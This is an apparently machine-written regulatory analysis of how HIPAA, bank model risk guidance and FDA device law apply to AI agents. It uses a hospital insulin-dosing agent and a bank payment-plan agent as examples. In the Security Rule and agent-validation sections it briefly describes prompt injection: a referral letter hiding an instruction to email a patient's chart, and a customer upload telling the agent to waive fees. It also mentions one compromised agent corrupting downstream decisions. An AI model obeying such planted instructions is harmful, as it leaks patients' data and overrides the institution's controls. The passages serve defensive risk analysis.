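# What HIPAA, bank model risk guidance and medical device rules reveal about setting, checking and enforcing requirements on AI behaviour

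## What are the three regimes, and what can they show about AI behaviour?

Officials now have to adapt three bodies of United States regulation to artificial intelligence: the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), federal guidance on model risk in banking, and the medical device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). HIPAA protects patients' information. The model risk guidance advises banks on managing the statistical models they use to approve loans and measure risk. The device rules set out what a manufacturer must show before it sells a product for diagnosing or treating people. All three are older than the chatbots and software agents that hospitals and banks now use.

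### Where the rules came from

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, partly to make the health care system more efficient. The law required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to adopt national standards for electronic transactions. According to HHS, Congress also recognised that electronic technology could erode privacy, so it ordered federal protection for identifiable health information. Existing state and federal laws had left large gaps. In HHS's example, a health plan passes a patient's information to a lender without the patient's permission, and the lender then refuses the patient a mortgage. HHS published its Privacy Rule in December 2000, and most organisations had to comply from April 2003. A Security Rule for electronic records took effect two years later.

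HIPAA is binding law, but only for certain organisations, not everyone who holds medical information. It applies directly to *covered entities*: health plans, clearing houses (firms that convert billing data into standard formats) and providers that bill electronically. A company that handles patient data for one of these, such as a cloud host, is a *business associate* and works under a contract that HIPAA requires. The rules cover *protected health information*, meaning identifiable health information held by an organisation that HIPAA covers. The Office for Civil Rights, part of HHS, oversees compliance. The federal rules set a minimum, so states may protect patients more strongly.

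By 2011 banks were using models to underwrite loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold, and were applying them to increasingly complex products. That year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It warned of losses from decisions based on wrong or misused models. A model might contain an error, or a bank might apply a sound model to a product or market it was not designed for. The remedy was *model risk management*, which means listing, testing, monitoring and governing the models a bank relies on. Two of the guidance's terms recur in debates about AI. *Validation* means checking that a model is sound and works for its stated purpose, and *effective challenge* means critical review by people with the skill, independence and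 standing to force changes.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a revised text, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The revised text has little legal force. The OCC told banks in the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that departing from the guidance would not lead to supervisory criticism. But a footnote in the revised text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. *Examiners*, the regulators' employees who inspect banks, can therefore still enforce the rules against those violations and practices, but not the guidance itself.

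Of the three regimes, device law arose most directly from concern about physical harm. From 1962 the FDA had to approve new drugs for both safety and effectiveness, but its authority over devices remained weaker. *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026) recounts that President Nixon asked Congress for minimum standards in 1969, and that a government study, the Cooper Committee report, then recommended sorting devices into three regulatory categories. Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, says concern about the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, also spurred interest in legislation. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, puts the number of reported injuries in the thousands. The trade magazine MD+DI cautions against treating the Dalkon Shield as the sole cause of the law, because the controversy broke out when the framers were already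 at work. It says no single disaster drove device law the way thalidomide had driven drug reform.

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bind manufacturers, and the FDA enforces them. Their aim is a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, and the requirements are stricter for products in higher risk classes. Manufacturers have *premarket* duties, which they must meet before selling a device, and *postmarket* duties, which apply afterwards. A product's *intended use*, the purpose its maker claims for it, determines whether it is a medical device and what the maker must prove about it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the statutory definition of a device. Much of what the FDA has written about AI in particular is guidance, which, unlike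 the statute, is not binding.

### Information, estimates and claims

HIPAA governs who may use or disclose a patient's data, and for what purpose. The bank guidance covers how banks rely on a model's estimates. Medical device law covers the purpose a manufacturer claims for a product and the evidence for that claim.

| | HIPAA | Bank guidance on model risk | Medical device law |
|---|---|---|---|
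| Object of regulation | Use, disclosure and security of identifiable health information | Reliance on quantitative estimates from models | Products with a claimed medical purpose |
| Timing of checks | Mostly after a complaint or a reported breach; no approval in advance | Normally before a model's first use, then during use | Before sale for most AI devices, and again after many changes; reports of harm afterwards |
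| Who checks | HHS Office for Civil Rights | The bank's own reviewers, then examiners from its federal regulator | The FDA, working from the manufacturer's evidence |
| Legal force | Binding statute and regulations | Non-binding guidance, with enforceable law on unsafe practices behind it | Binding statute and regulations, with non-binding guidance on AI |

None of the three regimes was written to govern how software behaves, and all three leave gaps. A hospital chatbot that gives dangerous advice without misusing anyone's data may break no privacy rule. A bank's assistant that promises a customer a refund has produced no quantitative estimate, so it probably isn't a "model" as the agencies defined the word. Congress has excluded software from the definition of a device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Two chatbots with much the same abilities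 could therefore be classified differently because their makers claim different purposes for them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people have proposed regulating generative systems in medicine less like devices and more like health care providers, whose conduct the law already supervises.

### Rules about what a system does

*Generative AI* produces text, images or other content, usually from open-ended requests. *Agentic AI*, or an *AI agent*, plans and carries out several steps using tools or other software, so it can take actions such as looking up a record, filling in a form or moving money. Both often use a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that usually comes from an outside company. In that case, the hospital or bank that answers to a regulator did not build the main component and has seen little of how it works.

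A *behavioural requirement* is a rule about what an AI system must, may or must not do in use, such as "The agent must not reveal a diagnosis to anyone outside the care team". "The developer must document its training data" is a rule about how to build a system, and a developer could follow it fully and still release an agent that reveals confidential information.

A behavioural requirement has to be specified, audited and enforced. *Specifying* it means writing the rule precisely enough that different people would agree on whether a system had broken it. The rule about diagnoses, for example, needs to settle who belongs to the care team and whether a note that mentions insulin has revealed diabetes. *Auditing* means finding out whether the system behaves as the rule demands, through tests before release or through logs and inspections afterwards. *Enforcing* means attaching a consequence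 to a breach, which requires deciding whether the hospital, the software vendor or the maker of the foundation model should bear it. A regime can do one of these tasks well without doing the others well. HIPAA carries penalties, but HHS does not certify products as compliant with the Privacy Rule, so a hospital that buys an AI system gets no official judgement beforehand on whether it complies. The bank guidance says much about how to check a model but sets no penalty for ignoring the advice.

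A framework for examiners that the OCC (2026) issued in November comes closer to describing AI conduct directly than anything else from these regulators. It uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, which an executive order had made the federal government's preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The OCC defines a system's purpose by the actions it has permission to execute, and suggests ranking risk by the consequences of failure and how much agency the system is given. A simple rules-based agent with authority to start payments could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The 2011 guidance, by contrast, dealt with quantitative estimates. The new framework creates no enforceable standards, and anything it says a bank "may" document is optional, according to the law firm Morrison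 Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The same framework distinguishes two kinds of human supervision. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The OCC adds that this person needs the practical ability to intervene, as well as the authority.

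Suppose an AI agent at a hospital reads a diabetic patient's record and suggests an insulin dose, which a doctor must approve. The patient recovers and receives a bill too large to pay at once. An AI agent at the patient's bank then decides whether to offer a payment plan, and on what terms, while an employee monitors these decisions on a screen and can halt any of them.

The doctor is in the loop, and the bank employee is on the loop. HIPAA applies to the agent's reading of the record, and device law may apply to the dose it suggests, depending on what the agent's maker claims for it. If the bank uses a conventional statistical score to estimate whether the patient will repay, the 2026 model risk guidance applies to the score. It doesn't apply to the agent that reads the score and makes the decision, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI. If the diagnosis comes with the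 bill, the bank's agent might count it against the patient, which is very similar to the mortgage refusal that HHS used to explain why the Privacy Rule exists.

### Regulation as an unplanned experiment

Similar AI technology came under three sets of rules within a few years. The rules differ in what they cover, when they apply and how binding they are, and the officials in charge responded differently. HHS has mostly relied on its general rules. Its list of privacy guidance, reviewed in April 2026, has entries on online tracking, audio-only telehealth and workplace wellness programmes, but no title about AI. The bank agencies excluded the new systems from their guidance that month, but supervision continued. By June examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In September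 the umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners, as described by Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The FDA kept AI under existing device law and has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995.

Some people already treat this experience as a model to copy. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners have tools they can use without waiting for new rules. Patrick Harker knows those tools from his time as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The record can only partly settle whether those tools work on agents.

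Some lessons come from the wording of the rules alone. For example, a definition of "model" that requires a quantitative estimate does not cover a system that writes letters. Claims about effects are much harder to support. To show that HIPAA has made hospitals' AI better at keeping patient information private, or that validation has prevented bad lending, we would need to know what similar hospitals and banks did without the rule. There is no such control group, because federal rules began to apply to whole industries at about the same time, and the few organisations outside them, such as doctors who never bill electronically, differ in other ways. Malpractice suits, state laws and customers' contracts also affect behaviour. The public record is uneven too, since HHS publishes its settlements and the FDA lists authorised devices, while the findings of bank examinations are confidential.

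The rules have also changed during the period being studied. A bank that launched a generative assistant in 2025 did so under the 2011 guidance, could no longer use it as a reference from April 2026, and gained the OCC's examiner framework in November, which the OCC calls a "living document" and expects to revise. Congress changed device law in 2016, when it excluded several kinds of software, and again in 2022, when it let the FDA authorise planned changes to a device in advance. AI models were improving throughout, so a comparison of bank errors before and after April 2026 would mix the effects of the new guidance and better software, which would be difficult to separate.

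The most awkward limit of this evidence is that it comes mostly from older kinds of software. According to the Congressional Research Service, none of the roughly 1,450 authorised devices appears to be generative, and most belong to radiology, cardiology and neurology. The FDA's demands may be hard for generative products to meet, their makers may be wording their claims to stay outside device law, or it may simply be early. (In March 2026 the FDA gave one patient-facing generative product, from RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds review but does not permit sale.) Banking's experience is also mostly with older tools, such as credit scores and loss forecasts. A program that marks suspected tumours on scans gives one kind of answer to one kind of input, so a tester can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. An agent that reads a whole record, talks with a doctor and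 proposes a dose has no such fixed range of answers to check. Experience with the older programs is therefore a better guide to who should do the checking, and how independent they need to be, than to whether the same tests would catch an agent's mistakes.

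## What does HIPAA require when an AI system handles patient records?

HIPAA has no separate rules for AI. A hospital that connects a *language model*, generative AI that reads and writes text, to its patient records has the same duties as with any other software. It must have a permitted purpose, limit the information to what that purpose requires, sign a contract with any outside company that handles the data, and keep the system secure.

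Paula Stannard, who directs the Office for Civil Rights, told an industry conference in April 2026 that organisations should apply the Security Rule to AI in the same way as to any other technology, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). Her office warned in particular of data leaks, "data poisoning" (tampering with the data a model learns from) and the exposure of patient information to a supplier that has not signed the required contract.

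Once it is clear that the HIPAA rules apply, hospitals still have to work out how to apply them to an AI system, because the drafters had human staff and conventional databases in mind. Most of the duties are in Part 164 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### A permitted purpose

Under section 164.502(a), a covered entity may use or disclose protected health information only if the Privacy Rule permits or requires it. The broadest permission is in section 164.506, which lets a hospital use records without the patient's authorisation for treatment, payment and "health care operations". Operations include quality reviews, staff training, audits and general management. Most marketing, and most other purposes the rule doesn't list, require the patient's signed authorisation under section 164.508.

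Common uses of language models fit these categories fairly easily. Summarising a consultation for the doctor is treatment, drafting an insurance claim is payment, and searching for patients who have missed check-ups may be treatment or operations. The definition of "use" in section 160.103 includes examining and analysing information, so a hospital uses all the information it feeds into a model, including any that doesn't appear in the answer.

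An agent's purpose in using patient information can change partway through a job. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to arrange a patient's discharge. It reads the chart, writes to the family doctor, books transport and sends a claim to the insurer. These steps move from treatment into operations and payment. If the agent also types the patient's name and diagnosis into a public search engine to find a local clinic, the hospital has disclosed them to a company that has no contract with it and probably no legal basis for receiving them, even though the nurse's instruction was lawful.

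### How much of the record is necessary?

The *minimum necessary standard*, in section 164.502(b), requires reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request no more patient information than the purpose needs. Under section 164.514(d), a hospital must identify which members of its workforce need access, and to which categories of information. It must also have a specific justification for using, disclosing or requesting an entire medical record.

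Current language models can take in a great deal of text at once, so the simplest way to build a medical assistant is to put the patient's whole chart into the model's *context*, the text it works from for a particular request, and let it pick out what is relevant.

A hospital has a reasonable argument for sending the model a patient's whole record, because nobody can be sure in advance which facts will matter. For example, an old letter may mention a steroid prescription, and steroids can raise a patient's blood sugar and change the right dose of insulin. But conventional software can fetch recent test results and current medicines first, and the model can request more if needed. Where that works about as well, the hospital would struggle to justify sending everything merely because it was easier to program. The justification is much stronger for a task such as summarising a patient's full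 history, where the doctor has asked for the whole record.

Under section 164.502(b)(2), the minimum necessary standard does not apply to disclosures to the patient, uses the patient has authorised, or disclosures that the law requires. It also does not apply when a health care provider requests or receives information for treatment.

This last exception covers disclosures and requests but not a hospital's internal *uses*, so the common shorthand "treatment is exempt" is too broad. When a hospital's own agent reads a patient's chart, the hospital must still limit access by role, although its policy may give clinicians the whole record of a patient they are treating. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the hospital is disclosing the record to a software supplier, which is not a health care provider. The hospital could argue that the supplier is only a tool of the treating doctor.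 The exception's wording doesn't settle whether that is right, so a cautious hospital would filter the record before sending it.

### Suppliers and training data

When an AI company is a hospital's business associate, sections 164.502(e) and 164.504(e) require the contract between them to state what the company may do with the data and to make the company protect the data, report misuse and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. For example, a hospital might buy an agent from a start-up that uses another firm's foundation model on a third firm's cloud. Each company that handles patient information then needs a contract with the company it supplies.

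An agent that can choose its own tools may add to that chain while running, for example by sending a scanned letter to an outside translation service. The practical remedy is to restrict the agent to a list of services that already have contracts.

Whether a supplier may train its models on patient records depends first on its contract with the hospital. In general, the contract may not allow the supplier to do anything with the information that the hospital could not lawfully do itself. Tuning a model to improve the hospital's own discharge summaries could count as hospital operations. Training a general product for sale to other customers is harder to defend, because it serves the supplier's own purpose.

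Suppliers could argue that two provisions allow them to train AI on patient information. A contract may let them use the information for their own "proper management and administration", and may let them combine several hospitals' data for analyses that serve those hospitals' operations. Neither provision mentions AI training. For either to cover a commercial model, product development would have to count as administration, or future customers would have to count as the hospitals that supplied the data.

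The safer route is to obtain patients' authorisation or de-identify their records. HHS recognises two methods of doing the latter. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small, or the organisation can remove a fixed list of identifiers. The Privacy Rule does not restrict data that meets either test. Doctors' notes are difficult to de-identify, though, because a rare disease and a remark about the patient's job may identify someone even after the name is removed. The supplier also needs the hospital's permission to de-identify the records, because doing so is itself a use of them.

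When the contract ends, the supplier must return or destroy the patient information if feasible. It can delete its copies of the records, but removing their influence from a trained model is much harder. It is easier to forbid training at the outset, and Morgan Lewis suggests that hospitals consider contract terms restricting the use of patient information to train or improve models without appropriate authorisation. The firm also suggests a right to audit the supplier.

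### Who is the user, and what must the log show?

The Security Rule first requires a *risk analysis*, an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to electronic patient information (section 164.308(a)(1)). For a language model, the hospital would need to know where the supplier stores the text of each request, how long it keeps that text and who can read it. An agent needs a broader analysis because it can act. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a referral letter to email the patient's chart elsewhere, and an agent with access to email might follow it.

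The Office for Civil Rights is taking steps to enforce this duty. Morgan Lewis reports that the office's enforcement campaign has targeted organisations that never completed a thorough risk analysis, and is now expanding to those that fail to complete a detailed plan for managing the risks.

Section 164.312(a), on access control, requires systems to admit only the "persons or software programs" to which the organisation has granted access rights. Under this wording, an AI agent can have its own access rights and doesn't have to use a person's. The section also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user, but it has no instructions for cases in which a doctor makes a request and software carries it out.

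Each agent is best given its own login, with a record of the person it is working for. If the agent signs in as the doctor, the log will list hundreds of pages under the doctor's name that the doctor never opened. If every agent in the hospital shares one service account, no one can tell from the log who asked for what. The agent's access should also be no wider than that of the person it is working for, and often narrower, since a doctor who may open any chart on the ward doesn't need an agent that can open all of them at once.

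Section 164.312(b) requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that contain patient information, but it prescribes no format. Suppose that a single request leads an agent to make a dozen *tool calls*, or requests to other software. An entry reading "record opened, 10:42" would be of little use to someone investigating a leak. To reconstruct the event, the investigator would need to see:

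- who made the request, for which patient and for what purpose
- which agent and which version of the model handled it
- what information each tool call retrieved, and where the agent sent it
- what the agent produced or changed, and who approved it

The rule does not itself require the entries in this list, which are inferred from its purpose, so a hospital that kept only the times of access might argue that it had complied. A log containing a full copy of everything the model read would also give the hospital another store of patient information to protect. Recording the names of the fields the agent retrieved, with a link to the original record, would often be enough.

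The health sector has begun to fill in these details itself. In June 2026 the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, published an 87-page guide with five levels of AI autonomy, sample contract language and a plan for responding to AI incidents, according to Paubox, which sells secure email to health care organisations. The guide is advice and does not change what HIPAA requires.

### The stalled Security Rule proposal

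HHS proposed a much more specific Security Rule in January 2025. The current rule labels some measures "required" and others, such as encryption of stored data, "addressable", which means an organisation may use an alternative or do without if it documents a good reason. Slides from the training body Privacy + Security Academy (2025) summarise the proposal as making all addressable measures required, though HHS included limited exceptions.

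In the explanatory text, HHS applied the proposed duties to AI. An organisation would have to keep a written inventory of its technology, including AI software that handles electronic patient information, and a map of how that information moves through its systems. It would have to update the inventory and map at least once a year and after relevant changes. The risk analysis for an AI tool would consider the type and amount of patient information the tool accesses, who receives that information, and who receives the tool's output. HHS stated that patient information in training data, and in the prediction models and algorithms that an organisation maintains, remains protected.

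The inventory may be the most useful of these ideas for agents, since a hospital can't assess software it has forgotten about. But a list of products would show little about what each one is allowed to do. An agent becomes more dangerous when it gains permission to send email, but its inventory entry stays the same unless the hospital treats new permissions as a change that requires an update.

Health systems object mainly to the proposal's burden. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that industry groups said it would impose substantial new costs on an unreasonable timetable. HHS put the first-year cost at about $9 billion. In December 2025, more than 100 health care organisations, led by CHIME, an association of health care technology executives, asked the Health Secretary to withdraw the proposal. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026)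 reports that they also called it inconsistent with the administration's policy of deregulation. But the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a payments processor, caused the largest health data breach in US history and renewed the pressure for stronger rules.

HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but its regulatory agenda now lists the rule as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Alston & Bird still expects a final rule in some form, according to *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026). The date is only an estimate, and the existing rule applies in the meantime, as Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* points out. The clearest federal statement on securing patient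 information in AI systems is therefore not binding, because it is attached to a proposed rule.

### The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026

HHS did finalise separate changes to the Privacy Rule. It had proposed them in January 2021 and expected to finish in August 2026, but published the final rule on November 19. The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO. Most organisations must comply by July 19, 2027, with extra time to amend qualifying contracts with business associates.

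Much of the rule concerns patients' access to their own records. A hospital will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a request, with one possible 30-day extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Patients will be able to have electronic records sent to a personal health app. The rule distinguishes apps that work mainly for the patient from products that act for a health care organisation, and Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) notes that one technology company may offer both. An AI company could therefore be subject to HIPAA when it holds a lab result as a hospital's supplier, but not when it holds the same result through an app the patient chose.

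The rule also permits new disclosures. According to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, section 164.506(c)(6) lets a hospital or health plan share a person's information without their authorisation with social services agencies, community organisations and similar bodies to coordinate that person's care. An AI agent that arranges housing for a patient with diabetes could rely on this permission. But a housing agency is not a health care provider, so the treatment exception would not excuse the agent from limiting what it sends.

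The 2021 proposal also contained a new exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination and case management, according to Fenwick's *HHS’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (July 2026) listed it only as something the final rule might include, for disclosures involving health plans. The exception matters more for AI than the new deadlines do, because it would let a health plan's agent gather far more of a patient's record without justifying each field. The proposal has no legal force, so a plan could not rely on the exception unless the final regulation includes it.

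### Insulin and the insurance claim

In this example, the hospital agent that suggests an insulin dose also prepares the claim to the patient's insurer, and the hospital has given it access to the whole records system. The entries below are illustrative, since what a dose or a claim requires varies by case.

| Information the agent can reach | Needed for the dose? | Needed for the claim? | Main HIPAA constraint |
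|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose readings, kidney function, weight | Yes | Usually not | Minimum necessary, for the claim |
| Current medicines and allergies | Yes | Only items billed | Minimum necessary, for the claim |
| Diabetes diagnosis | Yes | Yes, as a billing code | Permitted purpose |
| Old psychiatric consultation in the main chart | Rarely | No | Role-based access for the dose; minimum necessary for the claim |
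| Psychotherapy notes kept separately | No | No | Patient's authorisation, with narrow exceptions |
| Insurance number and charges | No | Yes | Role-based access, for the dose |
| Other patients' records | No | No | Access control |

HIPAA restricts the dosing task only loosely. Because the task is treatment, the minimum necessary limit does not apply if the hospital requests older records from another hospital. For its own chart, the hospital can adopt a policy that lets the clinicians treating the patient, and the software that assists them, see all of it. Access to other patients' records is the clearest problem, because no part of this patient's treatment requires it.

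The limit is tighter for the claim because payment has no equivalent exception. The insurer needs codes, dates and charges, and perhaps some supporting evidence, but not the old psychiatric consultation. If the agent moves straight from the dose to the claim, the consultation is still in its context, and the hospital is using it for payment even if the claim never mentions it. Starting a new session that contains only the billing fields would avoid this. In this respect, software may be easier to keep within the rule than a human billing clerk, who can't deliberately forget a chart.

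The bill can also reveal the diagnosis to the patient's bank. If the hospital contacts the bank directly to arrange payment, it would have trouble justifying sharing more than the amount and the account details. If the patient uploads an itemised bill to the bank's AI assistant, HIPAA does not limit what is shared, because neither the patient nor the bank is a covered entity in that exchange.

### True, safe and fair answers

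An agent could stay within all these limits and still recommend ten times the correct dose. Researchers have translated parts of the Privacy Rule into formal logic, but even those translations cover who may send what to whom, not whether the message is correct.

Two provisions come close to requiring accuracy. The Security Rule protects the "integrity" of patient information, but section 164.304 defines this as freedom from unauthorised alteration or destruction. An authorised AI agent that adds a made-up allergy to a chart doesn't obviously breach that definition. Section 164.526 lets patients ask for corrections to their records, but this helps only if they notice the mistake, and usually only after it has been recorded. Morgan Lewis advises providers to check that AI summaries match the consultation, which is sensible and goes further than either provision.

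HIPAA addresses fairness even less. A model could handle patients' data properly and still recommend worse treatment for those who speak little English. Discrimination in health care falls under separate civil rights laws, which the Office for Civil Rights also enforces, but an investigation into a leaked record would not ordinarily test whether the model's advice was equally good for all patients.

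## Why did US bank regulators take generative and agentic AI out of model risk guidance?

HIPAA does little to establish whether an AI system's answer is correct, but bank regulators have worried about correctness for years, at least where the answer is a number. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, issued in Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7, gave banks a method for deciding how far to trust a model. When the regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI because, they said, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Applying the 2011 method to a model that suits it, and then to an agent that doesn't, explains the exclusion more fully.

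### The 2011 method

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be judgements, such as a loan officer's rating of a company's managers, but the output had to be a number.

The agencies wrote the model risk guidance soon after the 2008 financial crisis. According to the American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and nobody had challenged those models independently enough.

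A bank following the guidance began with an inventory of its models, including those still in development and those recently retired. For each one, it recorded the purpose, inputs, any limits on use and validation status. It then gave more scrutiny to models with higher stakes, such as one that helped set the bank's capital, than to those with lower stakes, such as one that forecast demand for cash machines.

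Validation had three parts. Reviewers assessed a model's *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether its theory, data and assumptions suited its purpose. Once the model was in use, they did *ongoing monitoring* to check that it ran correctly, that staff used it as intended, and that changes in customers or markets had not made it unreliable. In *outcomes analysis*, they compared its predictions with what later happened.

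These checks accomplish little if the reviewers can't or won't criticise the model, so the guidance emphasised effective challenge. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching a loan product has little incentive to find fault with its model, and even an excellent analyst has no influence if managers ignore them.

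### Validating a credit scorecard

Take the bank that has to decide whether to offer a payment plan to the patient with diabetes. Suppose it uses an ordinary credit scorecard with two inputs: the number of payments the customer missed in the past year (m), and the customer's debts as a share of annual income (d). The scorecard combines them into one figure:

z = −3 + 0.8m + 1.5d

It then converts that figure into a probability of default:

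p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The patient has missed one payment and owes 40% of a year's income, so z is −1.6 and the probability of default is about 17%. Real scorecards have more inputs but work in much the same way.

A reviewer can examine every part of this. To judge conceptual soundness, the reviewer would ask whether missed payments predict default, where the weight of 0.8 came from, and whether the bank estimated it from similar customers. A scorecard built on credit card holders might be wrong for people with sudden hospital bills, many of whom have never missed a payment.

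Outcomes analysis is just as direct. Of 1,000 customers with a predicted probability of 17%, about 170 should default. If the defaults are independent, chance will rarely move the total by more than about 24 in either direction. A count of 180 is within that range, but 260 would mean that the scorecard underestimates the risk of default. In a recession defaults are not independent, and assuming that they are is close to the mistake in the pre-crisis models. The test also can't cover customers the bank refused, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. But the reviewers know what the scorecard predicted, for whom, and when they will be able to check.

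### The same checks on an agent

Now suppose the bank gives the whole task to an agent built on a foundation model. The agent reads the patient's message, looks up the account, consults the scorecard, discusses terms and sets up a plan.

This agent takes actions, so the bank has no prediction to compare with later events. Say the agent offers 24 months without interest and the patient pays on time. The offer may still have been needlessly generous, because the patient might have managed 12 months at the normal rate. To find out, the bank would have to randomly offer similar customers different terms, and even then it wouldn't learn whether the agent had described the terms honestly. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a good outcome before the analysis could start, which isn't necessary when the bank checks a forecast against what happened.

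The inputs are open-ended too. The scorecard accepts two numbers, while the agent accepts anything a customer can type or upload, such as a hardship letter, an itemised hospital bill that shows the diagnosis, or an instruction, copied from a website, to waive all fees. A reviewer can't list the possible inputs, let alone test across their range. Conceptual soundness is also harder to judge. A reviewer can read the scorecard's weight for missed payments, but a foundation model has billions of internal settings, and none is labelled "diagnosis". To learn whether the diagnosis affects the offer, the reviewer would have to experiment, for instance by submitting the same bill with and without it.

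The agent's behaviour can also vary between runs. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an agent may treat two identical requests differently, whereas a scorecard gives the same customer the same score every time. Suppose the agent wrongly waives a fee in one conversation out of 200. A test of 100 conversations has about a 61% chance of missing the fault, and the bank would need to test roughly 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 10,000 conversations a month, the agent would wrongly waive about 50 fees each month.

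Finally, the agent runs on a model from an outside supplier. SR 11-7 already covered models that a bank buys. It called for the bank to get evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the model, rely more on its own tests where the vendor kept details secret, and plan for the possibility that the vendor would stop supplying the model. This is workable for a credit-scoring model that the vendor designed for that use. But the maker of a general-purpose model did not design it for payment plans, so it has little evidence to offer about that use. It may also update the model after the bank has finished testing.

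Large systems of agents are even harder to review with this method. SR 11-7 assumed separate models, each with a named owner and validator, but according to the American Banker column, agents often work in networks where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If eight agents in a row each do their step correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole process is correct only about 92% of the time, even though each agent might pass its own review. The column also cites a result from the company Galileo AI in which one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but it doesn't describe the set-up, so it is hard to know whether anything similar would happen in a bank.

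Much of the 2011 method still works for generative and agentic AI. A bank can list its agents, rank them by the harm they could do, name an owner for each and give independent reviewers the power to stop any of them, whether or not the output is a number. The problems are mostly in validation, especially outcomes analysis.

### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The exclusion of AI was one of several changes in SR 26-2, which is shorter and looser in most respects than SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The law firm Davis Polk reports a widely held view that the 2011 guidance was too prescriptive yet unclear in key places. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a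 summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that supervisors and banks had applied it more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small community banks. The OCC had already told those banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

The agencies narrowed the definition of a model to *complex* quantitative methods and dropped "mathematical" from the list of theories a model may apply. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that only follows fixed rules. The two-input scorecard probably still qualifies because it applies statistical theory, though a bank could argue that it isn't complex. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models at the same time.

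The $30 billion asset threshold is also new. Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, but the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) finds no figure in SR 11-7 itself. The $1 billion appears to come from the FDIC's 2017 letter adopting the guidance. The great majority of US banks have far less than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance is now more explicit about ranking models by importance. A bank considers a model's *inherent risk*, which depends on its complexity, assumptions and data, and its *materiality*, which depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. If both are low, the bank may just list the model and monitor its performance. The guidance keeps the three parts of validation but drops the detailed advice on techniques such as back-testing and checking computer code. It also keeps effective challenge, though the agencies now put less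 weight on separate reporting lines for validators and more on how rigorous the review is.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance based on the technology rather than the job it does. Suppose the bank replaced its scorecard with a language model that read the patient's application and returned "17%". The estimate would serve the same purpose and be harder to check, yet under the footnote's wording it would fall outside the guidance because generative AI produced it. A conventional machine-learning model that detects card fraud would still be covered.

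The agencies said a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. They also said they would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and on generative and agentic AI in particular. They had not issued it by mid-June and do not appear to have done so since. Davis Polk told clients that future guidance would set out principles for AI, but the OCC's bulletin commits the agencies only to requesting information.

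### Was the exclusion sensible?

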